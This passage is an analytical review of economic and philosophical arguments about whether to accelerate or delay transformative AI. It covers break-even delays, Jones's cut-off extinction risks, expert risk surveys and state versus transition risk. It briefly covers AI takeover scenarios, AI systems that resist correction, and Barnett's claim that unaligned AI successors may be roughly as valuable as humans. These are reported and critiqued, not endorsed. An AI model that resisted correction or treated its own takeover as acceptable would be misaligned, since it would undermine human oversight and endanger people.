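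The same writer raises a harder problem. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to exponential growth and 99% to a plateau. The exponential future is so much larger that the expected value depends almost entirely on the most optimistic model. People who rely on small chances of vast futures to argue for safety can't easily object when others use the same method to argue for speed. But even under the exponential model, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about two percentage points.

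### Growth that accelerates and then stops

Another argument on the forum reaches Bostrom's conclusion from the history of growth. Over the very long run, world output has grown at an accelerating rate. David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to this history, and its central path reaches infinite output within this century. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the forum writer takes the trend to mean that growth will accelerate until it hits the limits set by energy, materials and the speed of light. In the writer's illustration, an extra billion dollars of output today might make the economy a trillion dollars larger in 2045. The economy would also reach its limits slightly sooner, so the returns would be enormous around 2046. From 2047 onwards the extra billion would make almost no difference, because the economy would be at its limits either way.

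Suppose the value of a year climbs from 1 to 1,000 over the next few decades and then stays at 1,000 for 10,000 years. By Ord's formula, starting the climb a year earlier gains 999 units of value out of roughly 10 million, or about one part in 10,000. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundred times as much.

One reader objected that this repeats Bostrom's argument and does not need super-exponential growth. The objection is largely right, since the speed of growth before the plateau makes no difference to the total as long as the plateau begins long before the end. The historical trend does add a reason to expect the plateau soon, which makes endless exponential growth less likely. The writer conceded that the trend may not continue. If the world settles into steady growth instead, a head start could compound for much longer.

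Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use the same picture against Cowen's case for compounding growth. They expect extra wealth to add less and less to welfare, and the Earth to support a limited population, so faster growth brings humanity to a plateau sooner without raising it. They see space settlement as the best longtermist reason for growth because it escapes this objection. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, so a civilization that sets out late will always be smaller than one that sets out early.

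The loss from cosmic expansion is permanent and proportional, like that from a small increase in extinction risk, but expansion takes billions of years to change much. A year's delay should therefore lose humanity roughly one part in billions of everything it could reach. For a future of a billion years, that is comparable to the loss in the first row of the break-even table. For a future of trillions of years, it would be the larger of the two losses, but still tiny compared with the loss from one percentage point of extinction risk.

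### Whether progress brings the end closer

All of these calculations assume that humanity's end date is fixed. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this assumption decides whether advancing progress is good at all. If the Sun or an asteroid ends humanity, the date is the same however fast people innovate. But if the end comes from something people build or from resources they use up, advancing progress by a year may also bring the end a year closer. Humanity then loses a year at the present level and gets nothing in return, so the change in value is −v0 × δ. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one song fewer.

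Greaves and MacAskill note the same exception. If advancing progress also hastens humanity's decline, reaching the 2030 level of progress in 2029 loses the value of 2029.

Ord argues that people who study the value of progress rarely ask what will end humanity, although the answer could reverse their conclusion. He thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually run forever, so there is always more growth to come after any growth that is brought forward. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. Advancing it is good in expectation if the probability that humanity's end date is fixed regardless of progress is greater than v0/vT, where v0 is the value of a present year and vT is the value of a final year. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, that probability needs to be only just over 10%.

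This rescue works quite well for AI, up to a point. Suppose AI has a probability p of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and that otherwise humanity lasts until some fixed and distant end. Bringing AI forward by a year then changes the value of the future by (1 − p) × vT − v0, where vT is the value of a later year and v0 the value of a present one. If the risk is 20% and later years are ten times as good as present ones, the gain is worth seven present years. So hurrying would be right even at quite high levels of risk, if it had no effect on that risk. But if the future would last 10,000 years, the gain disappears once hurrying by a year raises the probability of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points.

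One objection to Ord's model is that it undervalues progress because progress could protect humanity, for example by producing a defense against asteroids sooner. Ord accepts the possibility but thinks there is little natural risk to remove. The fossil record suggests that this risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, and new technology seems to have created larger risks. He also accepts that moving ahead by a year might let humanity skip a year's worth of some danger, which would make faster progress good even if later dangers came sooner.

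Another objection is that growth keeps societies stable, so a world growing at 3% to 5% a year is safer than a stagnant one. Ord finds this plausible, but he points out that it supports speeding up growth from 2% and may oppose speeding it up from 5%. It therefore does not support growth of 30%.

A critic on the forum objected that Ord's curve jumps to a higher level, whereas real progress takes time and people enjoy the years in between. A defender replied that a gradual change loses less value than a jump but still loses some, as long as humanity passes through its present stage faster and its end comes correspondingly sooner.

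The same critic doubted that anything done today has predictable effects beyond a few centuries. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and regard it as the most serious objection to strong longtermism. It would remove most of the long-run case for speed as well as the case against it. But extinction is the clearest example of an effect that does not fade. The critic could set extinction aside only by claiming that no action appreciably changes its probability and that the chance of it happening in the next ten years is about one in 10 million, a number few people who worry about AI would accept.

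The most important limitation of Ord's model for AI policy, which he acknowledges, is that it moves all progress forward together, including science, institutions and moral understanding. Real attempts to speed up AI would move some of these much further than others. Such uneven progress can change how long humanity lasts or what values guide it, and those effects grow with T. Ord thinks advancing progress can compete with reducing risk only if these effects supply most of its value.

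### Arriving late and never arriving

Ord also distinguishes moving progress forward once from speeding it up permanently. With a fixed end date, a permanent speed-up of 1% replaces about 1% of humanity's average years with years at the final level. Its value grows with the length of the future, so it can rival a reduction in extinction risk. Transformative AI looks like a permanent speed-up because it would raise the growth rate, but if someone else would eventually have built it, a developer who builds it sooner only moves progress forward once. Ord makes the same point about agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world.

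A two-year pause only delays AI, so it loses two years out of T, whereas a permanent ban loses whatever only AI could have provided in every year that follows. Greaves and Tarsney observe that if humanity lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settled space, it would still have achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. They say this would be an existential catastrophe on the broad definition.

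An essay on the forum extends the point to AI. It describes a scenario in which humanity, frightened of AI, lives on Earth for another 100,000 years at about today's level of welfare, until a supervolcano or asteroid destroys it. Humanity would then have realized a billionth of what was possible, which the essay treats as a loss on the same scale as immediate extinction.

If that is right, the case against a permanent ban is very strong. A ban that forfeits a share f of the future's value is better than going ahead only if the risk of extinction from AI is greater than f, so a ban that forfeits nearly everything makes sense only if AI is nearly certain to kill everyone. But the essay does little to show that advanced AI is necessary. It lists problems that look too hard for unaided people, such as governing settlements across interstellar distances. These may be too hard to solve in the next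 few centuries, but people might still solve them within a million years. If people without advanced AI took 10,000 years longer to reach the stars, then on a billion-year horizon the ban would forfeit one part in 100,000 of the future's value. At the natural extinction rates that Ord cites, humanity would probably survive those extra 10,000 years, though its own weapons and pathogens might shorten the time available.

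A ban would also have to be permanent, since one that collapsed after 1,000 years would amount to a long delay. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a political arrangement might become permanent. A world government would have no rivals to defeat it, and surveillance and AI-controlled police and armies could prevent a revolt. A government that banned advanced AI would have to do without some of those tools, which makes a permanent ban harder to imagine.

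Still, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters more than the years it loses directly. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and a pause has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban that forfeits almost everything. The pause then has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worth it. On a billion-year horizon, that 1% chance loses as much expected value as 8 million years of delay. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should therefore care more about whether a pause reliably ends than about whether it lasts two years or five.

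### Whether a machine economy would be worth having

So far we have assumed that an AI catastrophe would end all value. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might run factories and settle other stars, and output might keep growing at 30% a year. Bostrom's argument compares a settled universe with an empty one, so it may not apply to an AI takeover.

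In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett considers AIs that do not share human preferences. He argues that total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible regardless of whose it is, have no basic reason to prefer human descendants to such AIs. They should prefer a human future only if it would contain more conscious beings or better lives, and Barnett finds the evidence for that weak.

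Barnett sees no good reason to think that unaligned AIs would be less conscious than aligned ones. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. That suggests consciousness can arise more than once and in very different bodies. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way. Even unaligned systems would probably pick up many human ideas about value, because developers train AI systems largely on human writing. A system with a strange goal could still have a good life. Barnett compares an AI that enjoys making paperclips to a person who enjoys owning a luxury watch.

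Barnett also doesn't expect people to fill the universe with happy beings if they keep control. Few people are total utilitarians. Most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centers full of conscious minds. If the number of conscious machines depends mainly on which kind of machine is cheapest to employ, it could be much the same whether or not humans are in charge. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, work on alignment could be good or bad and may be roughly neutral. He thinks a long delay is clearly worthwhile only for people who value the survival of the human species as such, and he considers that preference a form of prejudice. He thinks AI killing everyone alive would be terrible, but not far worse than the deaths from aging that the same people face over the coming decades.

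Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, disagrees. Christiano thinks people imagine AI successors as something like their children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. A universe colonized by an automated PepsiCo, pursuing some machine version of profit, does not sound like a future to be proud of. Barnett replies that the automated PepsiCo might be conscious and might enjoy its work. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect nearly as much enjoyment as there could be.

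Other critics distinguish value that people create on purpose from value that arises by accident. One argued that almost all value in the long run will come from people or AIs who think carefully about what is good and then use resources to bring it about, and that even a small fraction of humanity doing this could produce far more value than the incidental satisfaction of workers in an economy with other aims. This is a good reply to Barnett's claim about economic efficiency, but it depends on humans being more likely than unaligned AIs to reflect in this way, which Barnett also considers uncertain.

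Some critics say that a universe run by AIs would be worse by human standards. Barnett asks whose standards those are, since people disagree, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. Critics answer that everyone has to judge by their own values, and that Barnett has given no positive evidence for his claim. Barnett replies that nobody has strong evidence either way, so the reasonable response is to suspend judgment.

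Let w be the expected value of a future run by unaligned AIs, as a fraction of the value of a human one. Preventing a takeover then saves only the share 1 − w, and the break-even delay becomes Δp × (1 − w) × T. If w is 0.5, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 5 million years on a billion-year horizon, instead of 10 million. If w is 0.99, it justifies up to 100,000 years. Barnett's argument therefore makes little practical difference to an impersonal longtermist unless w is extremely close to 1 or above it. Suspending judgment about w doesn't justify setting it to exactly 1, and a small departure from 1 in either direction would outweigh any plausible loss from delay.

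Uncertainty about w is also a reason to wait. People who keep control can study machine consciousness and still create AI successors later, whereas an extinct humanity can't reconsider. As one of Barnett's defenders points out, this option is valuable only if people would use it well. But even a modest chance that they would gives it some value, and keeping it open sacrifices little over a long horizon.

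Output figures can't settle any of this. In ordinary growth models, output matters because somebody consumes it. A fully automated economy could double its production of chips and rockets every few years without containing anyone who benefits. Some philosophers hold that having desires is enough for a being to matter morally, even without consciousness, and on their view such an economy might contain a great deal of value. It could also contain a great deal of harm. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Mistreatment could happen whether or not humans are in charge. If the machines doing the work were suffering, an economy that grew by 30% a year would add more suffering every year, and its output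 figures would look the same as if the machines were happy.

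## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

The break-even rule is a way to compare a delay with a reduction in risk. It does not settle how much risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were never developing transformative AI. Some economists have tried to calculate a cut-off risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile under a given model.

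In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the best-known work on this tradeoff, Charles Jones asks when the extra consumption that AI might bring is worth a chance of killing everyone. He uses his models to show what the answer depends on, and he describes some of the inputs as "completely made up".

### When to switch AI off

In Jones's simple model, society runs an advanced AI for T years and then switches it off for good. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. People survive with probability e^(−δT), and if they do, their consumption is e^(gT) times today's forever after. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at the start.

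The model also needs a value for being alive. American estimates put the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If death has a utility of zero and utility is logarithmic, the utility of a year is then 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Expected utility is

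e^(−δT) × (6 + gT).

Another year of AI adds g to the survivors' utility. It also adds a probability δ of losing everything they have, which is worth 6 + gT. Society should therefore continue as long as g is greater than δ × (6 + gT), and stop when

6 + gT = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

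If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. The value has to rise from 6 to 10, so gT is 4 and T is 40 years. Consumption grows by a factor of e^4, or about 55, and humanity survives with a probability of e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The model thus recommends a one-in-three chance of extinction, a result that Jones called surprising in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*

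The recommendation is sensitive to δ. If δ is 2%, then g/δ is only 5, a year of life is already worth more than that, and society should never switch the AI on. The expected gain is also small. Using the AI for 40 years raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7, with a 33% risk of extinction, while stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, with an 18% risk.

With more utility curvature, the value of a year of life rises much faster as consumption grows. When γ is 2, this value equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. When γ is 3, it equals 6.5c² − 0.5 and reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 27%. The table gives these results, which match the paper's, and applies the same rule to explosive growth of 30%.

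| γ | Years of use at 10% growth | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk | Years of use at 30% growth | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 80 | 26 billion-fold | 55% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% | 5.0 | 4.4-fold | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2.2-fold | 2.5% |

Tripling the growth rate makes a large difference to someone with logarithmic utility and almost none to someone with γ of 2 or 3.

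People with different incomes should also disagree. Suppose γ is 2, growth is 10% and the annual risk is 2%. Under the rule, an American with average consumption should refuse the risk, and someone with less than 86% of that consumption should accept it. According to SIEPR, Jones thinks that poorer countries may tolerate more risk for this reason, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more than the average person.

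The simple model assumes that consumption grows only while the AI is running, which favors AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% growth in all other years. With nearly logarithmic utility, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

### Why infinite wealth justifies little risk

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With it, consumption grows at 10% or becomes infinite at once, but there is a single probability of extinction at the moment of adoption. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. The cut-off risk is

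1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

Suppose γ is 2. The utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would make a year only a sixth better. Jones's effective discount rate is 2%, so an endless series of years at the maximum is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth at 2% gives 325. The cut-off risk for infinite consumption is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. For growth of 10% it is 4.9%, and for 30% it is 6.3%.

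For any γ above 1, the cut-off for infinite consumption is

1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. The first fraction is the share of the best possible life that people still lack. It is one seventh when γ is 2. The second fraction allows for the part of this gap that ordinary growth would close anyway, and with Jones's numbers that is half.

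The next table gives his cut-offs, with and without a halving of the death rate. He does not tabulate γ = 1.5, so that row is calculated from his formula.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

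When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and in the model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for such gambles.

The cut-offs apply to a choice between AI and a permanent ban, so they do not show that a 4% risk is worth taking this year if waiting would reduce it to 2%. Jones makes this point too, and adds that his calculation applies once further delay no longer makes AI safer. He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, so their cut-offs would be lower.

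### Longer lives and larger populations

Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2 and growth at 10%, this raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer life, since the cut-off would still be about 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Diminishing marginal utility reduces the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. A person could reasonably accept some risk of dying now for a chance to live to 200.

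This result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so that when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would be the same size as without AI, and the cut-off would return to 4.9%. Jones defends the result with a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long. A utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% for that, but the population doubles in this example too. In both calculations, an additional year of life has the same value whoever lives it, so neither captures any special interest that people alive today have in living longer, which is the subject of Bostrom's later paper.

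In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) shows that the highest acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on how a model counts population. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year and welfare rises in proportion to population, the cut-off is 52%. It falls to 36% if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8% in a version with still more curvature. In the proportional version, fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk. Harsimony regards this as a defect because a society that used such a rule repeatedly would eventually destroy itself.

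### How the weight on the future changes the cut-off

In the simple model, everything happens at once, so the discount rate and population size multiply the gain and the loss equally and cancel out. They matter in the richer model, where the effective discount rate is the planner's rate of time preference, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Births reduce this rate because a growing population gives later years more weight.

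Jones lowers this rate from 2% to 0.55%. If AI does not lengthen lives, the cut-off for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. It falls because a lower rate makes the future that extinction would destroy more valuable and gives ordinary growth longer to provide the same wealth. The cut-off approaches zero as the rate does, which agrees with the longtermist case for caution.

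If AI does lengthen lives, the cut-off instead rises to about 91% for both values of γ. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future count for eleven times as much.

Longtermists have reason to be wary of the 91% figure, because it requires the population with AI to grow half a percentage point a year faster than the population without it for as long as the future matters. After 10,000 years, the population with AI would be more than 10^21 times as large as the one without it. Ord's objection to endless exponential growth in value applies here too. The model also assumes that medicine without AI would never reduce the death rate. If it would achieve the same reduction a century or two later, the gain from AI would be temporary and, over a long horizon, would justify very little extinction risk.

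### Extinction that comes later

In Jones's richer model, all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that arise later. They argue that explosive growth requires AI systems to take over important decisions, because human decision-makers would hold the economy back. Such systems might have harmful goals from the beginning. They might also start with good goals and later resist correction, or cause damage that builds up as the economy grows.

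The table shows what their planner would tolerate if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% and the discount rate were 3%.

| Form of the risk | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | After 42 years or more | After 196 years or more | After 379 years or more |
| Single risk at the takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% initial risk | Any probability | 1.2% | None |
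| Annual risk that rises with consumption towards a ceiling | Ceiling of 1.7% | Ceiling of 0.009% | Ceiling of 0.00004% |

The planner tolerates more risk when it comes later because of the 3% discount rate. A longtermist who rejects discounting future well-being would not apply that rate. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, any future that ends in extinction is infinitely worse than one that never ends.

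They prefer γ = 1.5 and conclude that a planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. But their cut-off of 0.28% is far below the 10% to 17% that Jones's formula gives for the same γ, mainly because of how they measure the value of life. They set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, people would then already have more than 99% of the utility that any amount of wealth could provide, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones uses an estimate of six years. Replacing 430 with six in their calculation, with the same growth and discount rates, raises the cut-off to about 16%. Their low figures are therefore weak evidence about how much risk people would want to take, though their point about the timing of extinction still holds.

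They also calculate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, that loss would put consumption only about seven years behind.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. To someone who values their life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened.

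In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

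Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average justified spending on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. That share rose to 86.5% when he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

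In a third of the original simulations, the optimal spending was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, spending would stop being worthwhile if it were a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1%.

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest part of the argument, because there is hardly any evidence about it. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worried about what $100 billion a year might do. Jones allows for useless spending but not for harmful spending. His result is still stronger than the case against deploying AI, since it requires only a small risk and a moderately effective way to reduce that risk. It also bears on the pace of development, because a slowdown, like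 safety spending, gives up resources for safety and is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer.

### What experts think the risk is

The largest survey of AI researchers, carried out by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey used four versions of the question, with different wording and similar outcomes. Three had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For extinction within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

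These answers are now three years old, and newer evidence is thinner. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the main question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before it began, but people who attend a talk about AI risk are likely to be more worried than most. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though they could want this for many reasons besides extinction. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the probability that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports, but this is one person's estimate.

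Forecasters tend to give lower estimates. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of 0.38% from a group of forecasters with unusually good records. They also cite the prediction site Metaculus, where the mean forecast in March 2026 for near or total human extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. Forecasters on such a site have some incentive to underestimate the risk, because no one could score their forecasts after an extinction.

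| Estimate | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | About 3% |
| Harvard event audience, before the event | Adapted from the first question | Mean 50.5% |

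Someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe should use the mean, because the overall chance of catastrophe is an average of the individual probabilities. The mean of 16.2% is more than twice the cut-off for infinite consumption when γ is 2 and about equal to it when γ is 1.5, but well below the cut-offs with longer lives. The median of 5% is almost exactly the cut-off for 10% growth when γ is 2. Expert opinion therefore doesn't determine whether faster growth justifies the risk, even for someone who accepts Jones's model completely.

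The comparison is also rough. The cut-off applies to the risk from going ahead with AI, but the survey answers also account for the chance that nobody ever builds it, so they understate the relevant risk. On the other hand, the main survey question covers disempowerment, which people might survive with lives worth living. That would make going ahead somewhat less bad than the model assumes.

Experts may also disagree because some know more about the subject than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. This could mean the median is too low. But people who study AI safety may have chosen the field because they were already worried, so their higher estimates are not clearly more accurate.

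### How much better life could become

All these cut-offs depend on γ, which nobody can measure at the levels of wealth in question. Economists estimate it from how people save, work and insure themselves at ordinary incomes, and harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5. Nobody has data on what someone would do with 50 times the average American's consumption, let alone a billion times. The models also use γ to represent several different things. As Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, a person's willingness to let consumption vary from year to year may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

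The choice of γ implies a limit on how good life can get. If a year of life today is worth 6, the best possible year is worth 6 + 1/(γ − 1). That is 8 when γ is 1.5, 7 when it is 2 and 6.5 when it is 3. Someone who thinks advanced technology could bring new kinds of experience, not just more of what rich people already buy, may find these limits far too low. Cowen's guess that life could become twice as good corresponds to a γ of about 1.17. At that value, Jones's formula gives cut-offs of 21% for 10% growth and 43% for infinite consumption.

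The limit can be stated without γ. If the best achievable life is k times as good as today's, higher living standards alone can never justify an extinction risk greater than 1 − 1/k, because beyond that point the expected quality of life is lower than it is now. The limit is 50% if life could become twice as good, and 99% if it could become a hundred times as good. People who disagree about γ are largely disagreeing about k, which they can at least think about directly.

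If growth would continue without AI, the dispute over γ matters less to longtermists than it first appears. Suppose utility is logarithmic, the case that justifies the most risk, and physical limits stop consumption at a million times its present level. Growth of 10% would reach that limit in about 140 years, and ordinary growth of 2% would reach it in about 690. Without discounting, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for the faster growth is only about 2% if humanity lasts 10,000 years in total, and about 0.02% if it lasts a million. These cut-offs are low because AI brings the same wealth only several centuries sooner, which is a small part of such a long future.

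The acceptable risk is much higher if growth would stop without AI. With the same logarithmic utility and the same limit, it would be about 70%, because a world that stayed at today's living standards would be so much poorer than one with AI. This possibility deserves attention because new ideas have so far come from people, and birth rates are falling. SIEPR mentions Jones's suggestion that machines able to produce ideas could make up for slower population growth.

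## Whether moving faster raises or lowers total risk

Jones's cut-offs assume a world that is safe apart from AI. But nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change also pose some danger every year before transformative AI arrives. If AI would help end those dangers, developing it sooner could lower the total risk of existential catastrophe. Even someone who cared only about survival would then have a reason to accelerate AI development.

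### State risk and transition risk

Whether speed reduces risk depends on where the risk comes from. State risk continues as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A country with nuclear weapons might use them in any year, so 20 years of nuclear standoff are about twice as dangerous as 10. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. In the simplest case, it depends on which technologies people develop, not on how long development takes. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk".

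A reader of Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) compared the question of whether to move faster to the choice between walking and running through rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hang motionless in the air, you hit the same number at any speed.

AI poses both state risks and transition risks. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains, a system in use poses a state risk because it can act against its developers' intentions for as long as they keep running it. Training a stronger system poses a transition risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Slowing development adds months of state risk and, by itself, leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause stops the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues because existing systems keep running.

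### Crossing a dangerous period quickly

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modeled a society that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. In his model, faster growth in a dangerous period raises risk at first but improves the odds of long-run survival. However, catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and returns to research diminish quickly. The 2019 draft became a working paper in 2020. Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised it, later joined Aschenbrenner to rewrite it around a simpler model.

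In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate δ(A) that depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). The sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. A small stretch of technology dA takes dA/Ȧ years to cross, and each of those years carries the hazard δ(A). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and therefore halves the risk from it.

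Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get through a range of technology in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. Cumulative risk is 0.1, so the chance of surviving is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. At twice the speed, getting through takes 50 years and the chance of surviving rises to 95.1%.

The result holds even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's. Speeding up then raises the risk per year for a while, and people living through it may conclude that progress is making them less safe. But humanity would have had to pass through those risk levels eventually, and it now spends less time at them. The gain in technology must be permanent, however. If a boom lifts technology to a more dangerous level and a slump then returns it to its old path, humanity has faced extra danger without reducing the risk it still has to pass through.

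If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it. A permanent acceleration might still make X finite. Permanent stagnation makes X infinite, because even a small constant hazard accumulates without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

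This simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has so far made the world more dangerous, people who speed it up for the sake of safety are acting on "blind hope".

### Why richer societies might choose safety

They therefore add a society that can choose how much safety to buy. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share x of it. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

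δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifice. A planner who discounts the future at an ordinary rate chooses x.

As in Jones's models, people value safety more, relative to consumption, as they get richer. While they are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and risk rises with technology. Eventually the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and risk falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used similar models to explain pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a counterintuitive case for growth: if a sufficiently rich society would spend heavily on safety, humanity should try to become that rich soon, since every year before then carries some risk.

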